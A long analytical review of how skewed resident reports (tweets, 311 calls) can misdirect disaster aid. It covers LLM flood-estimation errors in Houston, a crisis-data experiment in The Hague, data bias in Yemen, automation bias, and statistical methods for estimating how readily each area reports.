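A tool that ranked these two ZIP codes by estimated flooding would put 77056 far ahead, although 77026 had almost twice as much of its area under water. ZIP code 77056 includes the Galleria, a largely commercial district on higher ground. Xiao and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often rankings reverse. The software retrieved 20 tweets and 20 records from 311 for each ZIP code, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the error. The model incorrectly estimated how much of the area those reports represented.

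Flooding can also be underestimated where few people post. Xiao and colleagues report near-zero estimates for some ZIP codes that flooded but had no local tweets or 311 records. Underestimates clustered towards the edge of the study area, where tweets were sparse. They warn that communities that use social media less may be under-represented, and they recommend manual review of estimates based on little evidence. Newer language models may be better at judging vivid tweets, but they can't make up for missing reports.

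### Whether imagery offsets missing posts

Aerial images don't depend on residents, so they could in principle fill this gap. Xiao and colleagues tested their system with different kinds of evidence removed. The table shows the average error in estimated flooding, in percentage points, for three versions of the system, all of which include 311 records and rainfall.

| Model | Tweets, no images | Images, no tweets | Both |
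|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.5 | 14.7 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse with images alone than with both tweets and images. For three of the four, images were a poor substitute for tweets, but GPT-5-mini did better with images alone than with tweets alone, and much better with both. Images were less useful for estimating damage to buildings. They improved only Qwen's estimates and made GPT-5-mini's about 3 points worse.

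This is partly because the aircraft took its pictures on 31 August, after most of the water had drained. A street that looked dry might have been under a metre of water three days earlier, so the system gives text more weight than images when it estimates flooding, and ignores images that seem to contradict the text.

That is a sensible way to handle late images, but it can hurt places where nobody posted. Suppose the text estimate is zero and the images strongly indicate that 60% of an area flooded. The rule for strong visual evidence gives text about three times the weight of images, so the combined estimate is roughly 15%. Another rule can use images alone when the text estimate is zero, but it applies only in some cases and cuts the visual estimate by at least a fifth. Rainfall readings should prevent some of these zeros, because the model receives the readings along with the text.

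The images also missed many of the places where they were most needed. They covered 110 of the 207 ZIP codes in the wider study area, mostly in the city centre and inner suburbs. The other 97 were mainly on the outskirts, where tweets were also sparse. The 311 records covered only 125 ZIP codes. The sources largely shared the same gap, so combining them could do little to fill it.

The average error without images was 2 to 3 points higher in those 97 ZIP codes for the Gemini models but, surprisingly, slightly lower for the other two. This is somewhat reassuring about overall accuracy, but the average treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, and only an underestimate would leave a district short of crews. A better test would compare average overestimates and average underestimates separately between places with many posts and places with few.

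Imagery could help more if aircraft or radar satellites covered the whole area when the flood was near its peak, and if the software treated a lack of posts as missing information. The Harvey test met neither condition, so it shows the limits of one system and one set of pictures rather than of imagery in general.

### Evidence from systems in use

Direct evidence that skewed reports have caused a deployed tool to misdirect disaster aid is weak. Support for this claim comes mainly from simulations, retrospective tests like the one on Harvey, and real systems that differ from disaster tools in important ways.

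The closest evidence comes from routine city services. Liu and colleagues studied 223,416 requests New Yorkers made about street trees between 2017 and 2020. After the researchers adjusted for the type of problem, they found that residents reported problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. When an agency handles requests in the order they arrive, a slower report means a later repair. Most of these requests did not concern a disaster, though a fallen tree can be a hazard, and first come, first served is a much simpler rule than most allocation tools would use.

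The best example from a humanitarian crisis involves people making decisions with survey data. *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 managers and analysts who worked on the response to Yemen's war, and on 47 reports and datasets. It describes a loop in which donors pay for data on the problems they already consider important. Aid organisations need money to collect data on neglected problems, such as domestic abuse and the recruitment of children into armed groups, but donors hesitate to fund work on a problem without evidence, so the data isn't collected and the problem stays unfunded.

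Restricted access also caused a geographical gap. One interviewee said that one year's food security assessments covered only the southern governorates, because the Houthi authorities had blocked assessments in the north. The interviewee estimated that the south had only 30% of Yemen's population.

This is stronger evidence of a loop in a real crisis than any of the policing simulations, and several interviewees independently described parts of the loop. But Paulus and colleagues did not measure how much aid went to the wrong places, and political pressure shaped both the data and the decisions. Donors with perfect data might still have favoured their own priorities. The case also involved no algorithm, so it can't show whether software would strengthen or weaken such a loop.

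Lee and colleagues warn that crisis software could overlook people who are missing from its data, but two failures they describe had other causes. In Indonesia, a warning system failed to detect a tsunami that killed more than 1,200 people. In Germany in 2021, forecasters correctly predicted extreme rain, but local officials dismissed the warnings as not credible. Failures like these can kill people even if residents' reports aren't skewed.

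A convincing case would need the tool's recommendations, a record of where crews went, and ground truth from areas with few reports. Ground truth is the hardest to get, and an unusually low number of reports can't replace it. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) gives the same caution about crime records.

The volunteers' spreadsheet from Harvey listed addresses that needed rescue, the priority of each request, and whether anyone had fulfilled it. A researcher could use it to check whether rescuers reached some neighbourhoods less often than others after a request. But every row began with a request, so the spreadsheet can't show how many stranded households were never listed.

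## Whether analysts and decision-makers correct skewed data

The software that misjudged flooding in Houston's ZIP codes would do less harm if someone noticed its mistakes before sending crews. People who build or promote such tools often rely on human review to catch these mistakes. The Markle Foundation's *AIDE Report* (2026) predicts that AI will improve decisions in emergency management "while keeping humans in the loop". *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) calls human feedback "essential for ensuring oversight and accountability". For this safeguard to work, people have to notice the skew, repair the data and change the decision. In the most direct experimental test, experienced professionals noticed part of the problem but did not repair any of it.

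### An epidemic with the records split between colleagues

Paulus and colleagues brought 24 people together in The Hague in January 2020 to respond to a fictional epidemic modelled on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Eleven were experienced analysts from groups such as MapAction and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, and ten were experienced decision-makers from organisations including the Red Cross and the US State Department. The other three were students, whom the researchers included because real crisis teams often have to take on new staff.

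The participants formed three groups, each responsible for one country. The analysts had two and a half hours to study the data and prepare maps and tables. The decision-makers then joined them for an hour, and each group placed a limited number of building blocks, each representing a ten-bed treatment centre, on a printed map.

The researchers had built a representational bias into the files. They split the infection records for each country's worst-hit district so that each analyst had only one month of them, and left the records for every other district complete. In the country called Noruwi, the worst-hit district was Niprusxem, with 310 cases. The table shows where it would rank among Noruwi's 14 districts in each file, calculated from the published case counts.

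| Records for Niprusxem | Cases | Rank by total cases |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 only | 5 | 14th |
| Month 2 only | 20 | 14th |
| Month 3 only | 125 | 5th |
| Month 4 only | 160 | 5th |
| All four months merged | 310 | 1st |

All three groups noticed that their members had different infection data. One group found out early and told the other two. Someone suggested merging the files on a shared drive, which would have taken only basic spreadsheet skills, but no group did. Typically, one member put their file in a shared folder and the others worked from that.

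No group noticed a second gap, in the data on hospital beds. One analyst in each group had the number of beds at each treatment facility, while the others had the same file with that column empty. Experienced analysts may have thought the empty column was normal, since 58% of entries in the real Ebola data lacked detailed capacity figures. Two conflicting counts for the same district are much easier to spot than an empty column. A district that sends no flood reports is also missing data, which suggests that analysts could easily overlook it.

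Efforts to correct the data declined as the deadline approached. With 20 minutes left, one analyst said that the data quality was questionable but that it was too late to look into it. The decision-makers later asked why some areas on a map were empty and whether the data were trustworthy. An analyst replied that there might be under-reporting and that group members had received different datasets. One decision-maker said that "indecision kills," and nobody fetched the missing records, which were on laptops in the same room.

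All three groups then placed their treatment centres using the biased figures. Paulus and colleagues don't report how many beds each district received or how many it would have received with merged data, so the size of the misallocation is unknown.

### Whether early errors persist

After placing the centres, participants filled in a survey that tested for confirmation bias. It listed ten new datasets, each with a one-sentence summary, and participants could request as many as they liked. Five summaries supported the group's choice of priority district and five opposed it. For example, one dataset showed many infected health workers there and another showed few.

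The 17 respondents chose an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. If they had no preference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (p = .011).

A preference like this could make an early mistake last. Suppose that each supporting dataset doubles a reader's odds that the chosen district is the right priority, and each opposing one halves them. After reading s supporting and o opposing datasets,

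new odds = old odds × 2^(s − o)

Someone who reads all ten pieces of evidence ends up no more or less confident than before, because the evidence is balanced. Someone who starts at 50% and reads the average selection from the survey ends up about 68% sure. If the group based its original choice on a file with 5 cases in Niprusxem instead of 310, the new data would make the group more confident in its mistake.

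The survey doesn't show that this happened. Participants never received the datasets they requested and couldn't move their treatment centres. They also wanted some contrary evidence, since 38% of those datasets opposed their decision. A manager who has just sent centres to a district might also ask about infected health workers there to prepare for the worst, a request that would look like confirmation bias in this survey.

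### How far the experiment can be trusted

The effective sample is even smaller than 24, because the decision to merge files was made by group and there were only three groups. Even if half of all such groups normally merged their files, the chance that none of three would do so is one in eight. The groups were also not fully independent, since one had told the others about the problem.

Paulus and colleagues blame the failure on time pressure and the wish for harmony within the groups. That fits what the observers saw, but the experiment had no control group with more time, or with complete data from the start. So it can't show that the deadline caused the failure, or that people with unbiased data would have been less prone to confirmation bias.

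The researchers also split the data in an artificial way. Colleagues rarely receive different months of the same district's records without explanation, and a real team might have asked whoever sent the files. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because the missing cases were in someone else's file, whereas reports that nobody sends after a flood are not in any file. The task didn't involve an algorithm either, and software that merged the files automatically would have put Niprusxem first.

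A later set of online experiments complicates the finding on confirmation bias. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they would help a company test AI and satellite technology for assessing crises. Participants then chose from ten article summaries, five in favour of such technology and five against.

| | People | Supporting articles chosen | Opposing articles chosen | p |
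|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 459 | 1.75 | 1.38 | Below .001 |
| Government and non-profit workers | 50 | 1.78 | 1.30 | .089 |
| Crisis experts | 21 | 1.38 | 1.67 | .60 |

The experts leaned slightly towards articles that opposed their own view, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that experience protects against confirmation bias. The experts' task was also less personal, since they were answering a question about a familiar debate, whereas the participants in The Hague had just spent an hour arguing over where to put treatment centres. The situation in The Hague is closer to disaster response, but with samples of 21 and 17 it is hard to say how strong confirmation bias is among professionals.

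The experts did show anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first number they see. Some saw a figure of $60,000 and others $58 million before estimating the average UN grant to countries for COVID-19. The first group's estimates averaged $11.4 million and the second group's averaged $18.0 million. An early count of flood reports could similarly anchor later estimates of damage. The experts also rated other people's decisions as more biased than their own, which may make them less inclined to check their own work.

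### Yemen, where staff knew but could not repair the data

The interviews about the response to Yemen's war cover real organisations over a longer period. Paulus and colleagues identified four kinds of bias from the interviews and the organisations' own documents.

| Bias | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Pressure from authorities, donors and agencies' own leaders | An interviewee described reworking figures 17 times because they did not satisfy donors or agency leaders |
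| Accessibility | Refused permits, fighting and disease | A nutrition survey left out three districts because of the war |
| Topical | Taboos, and authorities who removed survey questions | Organisations had verified 1,675 cases of child recruitment but believed the true number was much higher |
| Sampling | Little time, few staff and poorly chosen respondents | In an assessment of 53 households, 87% of respondents were men |

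Many staff clearly knew about these problems, since they described them to the researchers. One said that organisations left mistakes uncorrected because they feared admitting their own shortcomings. Another said that people believe in the "magic of numbers" and trust the final figure from a large survey without looking at how the surveyors collected the data.

Correcting the data could also be risky for an organisation. It could lose its permit to work in an area if it insisted on asking about domestic abuse, or displease its donor if it reported fewer beneficiaries than it had promised. The resulting gaps could then feed the funding loop described earlier. Headquarters and donors made decisions far from the field and had few ways to check the information they received.

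In the experiment, the groups in The Hague had the missing records but failed to merge them. Staff in the Yemen study faced a different problem, because they often had no way to get the missing data. For example, food security assessments for the north were blocked, so merging every agency's files would not have produced them.

The researchers asked about "challenges" and "data quality" without mentioning bias, so they probably didn't prompt these complaints. But they interviewed only English speakers and read only English documents, which may have left out some local staff. The interviews also can't show how often someone corrected a dataset before anyone else saw it.

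### When the advice comes from AI

Software could do some of the work that people neglected in the experiment, but it brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

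There is little direct evidence on how emergency managers respond to wrong AI advice. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes workshops in which most of the American emergency managers were cautious about AI and worried about bias and over-reliance. They may act differently during a storm.

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, put national security decision-makers from across the United States through a simulated crisis. They became more hesitant when they saw AI tools shaping events, but not when AI only assisted human analysts. Participants who thought AI could fully replace their professional work did not show this hesitation. The experiment measured how assertively participants acted, not whether they could spot a skewed recommendation.

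A small student poster, *Interoperability for Human AI Teaming and Decision Making in Extreme Contexts* (2026), is closer to that question but is much weaker evidence. When the AI appeared highly reliable and gave a rationale, about half of participants chose to rely on it fully, although this was the worse option. If the result holds up, adding a fluent explanation to a district ranking could make people less likely to question the ranking.

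Better measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

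Experience helped, but even the best radiologists got most of these cases wrong, although the evidence against the suggestion was in the image in front of them. A dispatcher looking at a ranking based on residents' reports doesn't have that evidence, because the ranking doesn't show flooded homes that nobody reported. But a dispatcher may know the city well enough to find a low ranking suspicious, while a radiologist has no such outside knowledge about a stranger's scan.

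### Warnings about the data or the AI

One response to skewed data is to attach a warning. Paulus tested this for crisis data in an online experiment with 606 lay participants, reported in his 2023 dissertation, *Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*. Participants imagined running an aid organisation in a war and chose whether to deliver food or shelter first, before seeing any data. They then received two datasets. The dataset supporting their choice covered either 80 or 20 of the country's 100 districts, and the dataset opposing it covered all 100. Participants rated the importance of five recommendations from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5.

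Coverage made no significant difference. Participants favoured the supporting dataset about as much when it left out 80 districts as when it left out 20, even though the description stated how many it covered. This suggests that a note about coverage may not make people discount a skewed map.

A warning about biased judgement made no significant difference either. But participants without a warning favoured the supporting dataset by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, by a rough calculation from the published statistics, so a warning had little confirmation bias to reduce. The participants were also lay people who took about four minutes on average, and professionals might take a warning more seriously.

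Pre-set ratings did reduce the preference for the supporting dataset. Some participants started with a form on which every recommendation from the supporting dataset was already rated 1 and every one from the complete dataset 5. They could change these ratings, and they ended up favouring the supporting dataset by about half a point less than participants who started with a blank form. Part of this effect is almost automatic, because anyone who left the ratings unchanged counted as having overcome their bias. The method also requires knowing in advance which dataset is better, and an agency that knew this could just use that dataset.

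Warnings about AI have had mixed results too. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people classified images made of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type. The table shows how often participants misclassified that type.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, with a warning about errors | 32% | 15% |
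| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely helped in the first phase. It helped more in the second, but the warned group still made more than twice as many errors as people who had never had the AI's help. Counting cells is far simpler than judging where a flood has done the most damage.

### Mindful debiasing

Paulus and colleagues propose "mindful debiasing" as a remedy for what they saw in The Hague. They define mindfulness as paying close attention to the content and context of information, staying open to data that don't fit existing categories, and being aware of one's own thinking. They suggest teaching it through bias-awareness training, large response exercises and post-crisis reviews, and building bias checks into crisis software. They did not test these proposals, and they present mindful debiasing as a possible strategy for future research.

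The proposal might have helped with the empty bed column, because a more attentive analyst could have asked why it was empty. But all three groups already knew that their infection data were incomplete and still did not merge their files. More awareness would probably not have been enough unless someone had been assigned to merge them and given time to do it. Decision-makers could also have refused to place any centres until the analysts had compared their files, which might have taken a few minutes of a one-hour session.

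Researchers should be able to test this by repeating the experiment with many more groups. Some groups would get mindfulness training, some would have to compare files, and some would get no help. The researchers could then measure how many beds each group sent to the worst-hit district to see whether either remedy changes where aid goes.

Neither remedy would supply the reports that residents never sent. To account for the missing reports, even a mindful analyst would need an estimate of how likely people in each district are to send them.

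## Estimating how readily each area reports

Researchers estimate how readily people report by using outside information, such as how many people live in a district or use a platform, or by analyzing the reports themselves. They often use the first approach for social media because it needs little data, but it tends to fail in the places that a disaster hits hardest.

### Dividing by residents, users or normal activity

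The simplest correction divides the number of disaster posts from area i, Pᵢ, by its number of residents, Nᵢ:

posts per resident = Pᵢ / Nᵢ

This removes the advantage of size, but a low rate can still mean either little damage or little posting.

Dividing by the number of people known to use the platform, Uᵢ, allows for differences in take-up:

posts per user = Pᵢ / Uᵢ

*Leveraging Twitter to gauge evacuation compliance* applies this to Hurricane Matthew, which struck the south-eastern United States in October 2016. The researchers assigned each user to the place where they tweeted most. To exclude visitors, they counted only people with more than ten tweets in the same city over the month around the storm.

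An agency needs a total rather than a rate, so it would multiply the result by the number of residents:

estimated posts if everyone used the platform = Nᵢ × Pᵢ / Uᵢ

Suppose two counties have 50,000 residents each. The first has 5,000 users, who send 500 posts, and the second has 100 users, who send 10. Multiplying posts per user by the number of residents gives an estimate of 5,000 for both, which is right if people without accounts had as much to report as people with them. If the disaster is a flood and the second county's users mostly live on high ground, its estimate is far too low. One extra post would also raise the second county's estimate by 500, but the first county's by only 10.

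The Matthew researchers avoided such unstable figures by keeping only the 151 counties with more than 50 active users. Those counties sent 96.7% of the Matthew tweets, but the excluded counties have no estimate, and an agency still has to decide whether to send crews there.

Another option is to compare disaster posts with the area's normal posting volume, Bᵢ, over an ordinary period of the same length:

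relative activity = Pᵢ / Bᵢ

This accounts for both how many users an area has and how often they post. But it assumes that people can post as easily as on a normal day, which is often untrue in a disaster. Hurricane Sandy's power cuts affected over 8.5 million people and lasted for weeks in some areas, according to *Performance of Social Network Sensors during Hurricane Sandy*.

Suppose two districts suffer equal storm damage, and users in each normally publish 1,000 posts a day. Without outages, users in each district would publish 200 posts about the storm, but a power cut stops 80% of users in the second from posting.

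| | District with power | District without power |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on a normal day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All posts during the storm | 1,000 | 200 |
| Storm posts | 200 | 40 |
| **Storm posts / normal posts** | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Storm posts / all posts during the storm** | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Dividing each district's reports by its posts on a normal day makes the blacked-out district seem to have a fifth as much damage as the other. Zou and colleagues, studying Hurricane Harvey, divided by all posts during the storm instead. This removes the error only if the people who can still post have as much damage as their neighbours, which seems unlikely because a house with power is probably less damaged than one without.

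The choice of baseline period matters too. Tweeting about hurricanes tends to peak before they arrive, according to research cited in *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans*. A baseline that includes the days just before landfall could therefore be too high, and the fall in activity afterwards might partly reflect fading interest. A sudden collapse in posting is still a useful sign that a network may have failed, but it doesn't show how many homes flooded.

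### Weighting groups to census shares

The corrections so far treat all residents of an area alike. Weighting instead tries to make the users resemble the population. Each group g, such as people over 65, gets the weight

w_g = share of the population in group g / share of the users in group g

If over-65s are 20% of residents but 4% of users, each of their posts gets a weight of five. This weighting assumes that over-65s who post have the same experiences as those who don't.

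An analyst also needs to know who the users are. *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (2020) uses estimates from Facebook's advertising platform of how many users belong to various groups. The researchers compared these estimates with official statistics to produce correction factors for each group. But the estimates don't show which users would post during a flood.

In the most thorough test of weighting, it often made predictions less accurate. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) used the language of 6.06 million Twitter users to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and poor health in up to 2,041 US counties. The researchers used software to estimate each user's age, gender, income and education from their tweets, then weighted users to match the census.

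The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual county figures. Without any weighting, it was 0.640.

| Weighted by | Standard weights | Adjusted guesses | Adjusted guesses and merged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.634 |

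One problem was that the software guessed too many users to be close to average. Giorgi and colleagues spread out the guesses to match a national survey of Twitter users, and the third column shows the results. The other problem was that users from small groups could be weighted too heavily. If one of a county's 100 users is over 65 and a fifth of its residents are, that person's tweets count 20 times. The last column shows the effect of merging neighbouring age or income bands until each had at least 50 users.

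They also tried adding k imaginary users who match the census. If n_g of a county's n users belong to group g, and p_g is the group's share of the population, the share of users becomes

(n_g + k × p_g) / (n + k)

With k = 10, the weight of the only older user falls from 20 to about 7. As k grows, every weight approaches 1, which means no correction. Both remedies for small groups work by weakening the correction where data are scarce, which is where an agency most needs it.

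Giorgi and colleagues' best combination of settings beat the unweighted predictions, most clearly for life satisfaction. But they were predicting a county's average health, which is easier than counting its flooded homes. They also excluded counties with fewer than 100 suitable accounts.

Even accurate weights correct only for the characteristics they include. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in data from online platforms, discusses a county health study that reweighted Twitter users. It notes that gender and ethnicity may not fully explain who chooses to use Twitter, and that the weights did not correct for including only users with geotags. In a flood, weights for age and income would likewise not account for whether a household has a phone signal.

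Weighting cannot correct for an area or group that has no posts, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. If no older resident of a district posts, the total omits their needs whatever the weight.

### What duplicate reports reveal

These corrections don't use duplicate reports, which city hotlines receive because several people often report the same fallen tree or broken street light. Liu and colleagues use the duplicates to estimate the reporting rate λ without knowing how many incidents occurred.

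A count of reported incidents can't show how readily an area reports, because it reflects only the number of incidents multiplied by the probability that each is reported. If every incident stays open for ten days, an area with 100 incidents and a rate of one report per incident every five days would have about 87 reported incidents on average, and so would an area with 178 incidents and a rate of one report per incident every 15 days. Liu and colleagues prove that the problem remains when incidents stay open for different lengths of time.

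Duplicates separate the two quantities. The first report shows that an incident exists. In a Poisson process, past reports don't affect future ones, so later reports keep arriving at the same rate λ. If researchers watch incident i for tᵢ days after its first report, the number of further reports, mᵢ, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λtᵢ. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a value of λ fits all the incidents together, is

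(Σmᵢ) log λ − λ Σtᵢ + a constant

It peaks where its slope, Σmᵢ/λ − Σtᵢ, is zero. The best estimate is therefore

λ = Σmᵢ / Σtᵢ = duplicates / observed incident-days

The inverse of the reporting rate, 1/λ, estimates the average unobserved delay between an incident and its first report. This assumes that the reporting rate is the same before the first report as after it.

Here is the calculation for two invented neighbourhoods with 50 reported incidents each.

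| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 40 | 10 |
| Incident-days after the first report | 200 | 150 |
| Estimated reports per day | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| **Estimated average delay** | 5 days | 15 days |
| 95% confidence interval for the delay | 3.7 to 7 days | 8 to 31 days |

If incidents stay open for ten days, residents report about 86% of them in A and 49% in B. The 50 incidents reported in each area therefore imply roughly 58 real ones in A and 103 in B, although a tool that counted only reported incidents would rank the two areas equally. The wide interval for B shows how uncertain its estimate is. Neighbourhoods that report slowly produce few duplicates, so their reporting rates are the hardest to estimate.

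### Where to start and stop counting

The count has to leave out first reports because every incident in the data has one by definition. Including them in the example would give 90 reports over 200 days in A and 60 over 150 days in B, or estimated rates of 0.45 and 0.40 per day. A threefold gap would almost disappear.

The choice of when to stop counting matters as much. The stopping point can depend on reports that have already arrived, so researchers can stop when an inspector visits, even if many calls prompted the visit. They can't stop at the last report, because that leaves out the time afterward when no reports came in. An incident with no duplicates would then add nothing to the total time, even though the lack of further reports is evidence of a low reporting rate.

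Liu and colleagues demonstrated these errors in a simulation where the true reporting rate was always 2 a day.

| Method | Estimate with 1 incident a day | Estimate with 5 incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| Count reported incidents per day | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Count duplicates until the incident ends | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Count duplicates until the last report | 9.0 | 8.6 |

For New York's street trees, the observation period ended at the inspection, the work order or 100 days after the first report, whichever came first. The 100-day cap limits how much time could be counted after somebody else has already dealt with the tree. Counting that time would make residents look slower to report than they are.

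Most neighbourhoods have too few duplicates of each kind to use the simple formula on its own. The researchers therefore fitted a regression in which the reporting rate depends on the type of problem, the inspector's risk score, the tree's condition and size, and the location. In the most detailed version, each census tract has its own term, which the model pulls towards the average of its neighbours, so the estimate for a tract with little data comes mostly from the tracts around it.

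### Findings from New York and Chicago

The New York analysis covers 81,638 tree incidents from the three years to June 2020. The Chicago data include 565,430 incidents, such as potholes, failed street lights and open fire hydrants, between March 2019 and July 2022. Fitting the model to all of the Chicago incidents would have taken too much computing power, so Liu and colleagues used a random sample of 100,000 for each run.

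People reported dangerous problems much faster than minor ones, which suggests that the method detects real differences in reporting. The table gives the estimated average delays for three examples in New York, each comparing two boroughs for the same tree condition and risk score.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal tree damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
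| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111 days | 221 days |

The gap between the boroughs is about twofold. The threefold gap that Liu and colleagues emphasise comes from comparing smaller areas within the boroughs. They also estimated slightly lower reporting rates in tracts with more reported incidents per tree, so an analyst who used incidents per tree to measure willingness to report would have ranked many tracts wrongly.

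The social pattern is much less consistent. The next table shows how the reporting rate changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas. Each figure comes from a separate model that also includes the type of problem.

| Characteristic of the area | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Income per person | +5% | −5% |
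| Residents with a college degree | +4% | −5% |
| White residents | +6% | No difference |
| Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |

*Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on how New York handles complaints, summarises this work as finding substantial socioeconomic disparities in reporting speed. The direction of these disparities differed between cities, with richer and more educated areas reporting faster in New York and slower in Chicago. The New York result is fairly secure, because Balachandar and colleagues found the same links with density, income, education and race using inspections instead of duplicates. Given the Chicago result, an agency elsewhere can't assume that its poorer districts report more slowly.

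These effects are also small compared with a threefold gap. A tract would need to be many standard deviations richer than another to report three times as fast because of income alone. Most of the variation between neighbourhoods must come from combinations of characteristics or from something the census doesn't record.

The size of the Manhattan gap also depends on a modelling choice. Most incidents had no duplicate reports, a larger share than a steady Poisson process would produce. The main model therefore assumes that about 66% of incidents could never draw a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or an official had marked the tree. Without this assumption, the estimates imply that Manhattan residents reported only about 3% faster than Queens residents. Liu and colleagues describe the two models' results as similar, which is true for types of problem but not for the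 comparison between Manhattan and Queens.

The main model is a better fit for the large number of incidents without duplicates, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it uses the same 66% for every borough. If more of Manhattan's requests are personal ones, for example, that would appear in the estimates as a difference in speed. So the evidence that neighbourhoods differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

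### Checking the estimates against storms

A storm gives researchers a rare chance to test a model of reporting delays, because they know roughly when the damage happened. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, up from the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues measured the time from noon to the first report of each incident over the next ten days. They compared these times with the predictions of a model they had trained only on earlier data.

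They sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. The average predicted and actual delays in the groups were close, with a correlation of 0.88. The model slightly overestimated the delays, and they suggest this is because people report faster after a storm, partly at the city's request. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20, and for Tropical Storm Ida a year later it was 0.13. These correlations are low partly because individual delays under a Poisson process vary widely around their average, so even a perfect model would predict single incidents poorly.

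The test is encouraging for the method in general but is weaker evidence about neighbourhoods. The predictions combine the type of problem, the risk and the location, so much of the match could come from people reporting hazards faster than damaged roots. The test also leaves out trees that nobody reported within ten days, and these may be concentrated in the areas that are slowest to report.

A further check used the time between the first and second reports of an incident, which the city records exactly. Predicted and actual times again matched well for groups of incidents, though the correlation for individual incidents was 0.21. This supports the model for the period after the first report, but can't test it for the unobserved period before.

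### Where duplicates are no help

The method works for public incidents that several strangers might notice, such as a flooded underpass or a fallen power line. Usually only one household sees a flooded kitchen, and that household may call once or not at all. The method therefore cannot cover problems inside homes, which include some of the most urgent needs in a disaster.

Reports also have to be independent. A street will look slow to report if neighbours agree that only one of them will call, because it will have few duplicates, and it will look fast if one person calls five times. New York gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details, which allowed them to remove many repeat calls, and a stricter filter barely changed the results. Social-media posts would be much harder to clean, because a hundred retweets of one photograph could all come from people who never saw the flood.

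The agency must also record which reports concern the same incident. New York's parks department did this only for requests it inspected, about 63% of the total, so the estimates cover only the problems it chose to inspect. Chicago marked duplicates whether or not anyone had inspected the problem.

Without such records, an analyst has to assume a reporting rate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a way to detect harm to particular groups from individual reports. Its method allows each group to have its own rates of true and false reports. It notes that neither rate can be estimated directly from the reports.

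The assumption of a steady reporting rate is the most worrying one in a disaster. Suppose a flood cuts a district's phone network for six hours, and dozens of residents report the same street as soon as the signal returns. The duplicates arrive minutes apart, so the formula gives a delay of minutes, even though everyone waited at least six hours. Rates from ordinary months can't reflect a network failure or a surge of calls either. An agency could use them as a starting point, but it would need to check separately whether people could report at all.

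### Calibrating damage records with satellite data

Satellites and other sensors can provide a separate signal of damage that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, use such a signal, which they call a proxy, to correct official records of disaster losses. They assume that

recorded loss = true loss + αA

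where A is 1 if a county's records are distorted and 0 if they aren't, and α is the size of the distortion. The proxy must depend on the true damage and not on how officials collect their figures.

A neural network first learns a compact description of each event from the proxies and from county data such as population and income. A second network then scores how distorted each record is, using differences in the recorded losses that this description can't explain. The method matches each county with a high score to several with low scores and similar damage. The average difference in their recorded losses is the estimate of α.

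Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on real data from trials of job training and health insurance, to which they added a known distortion. The table gives the range of average estimates across their settings.

| True distortion | Artificial data | Job-training trial | Health-insurance trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
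| 10 | 7.6 to 9.2 | 6.5 to 7.6 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

The method detects large distortions but underestimates them. In the trial data, the correction would leave between a fifth and a third of a distortion of 10 in place, and would overcorrect a distortion of 1.

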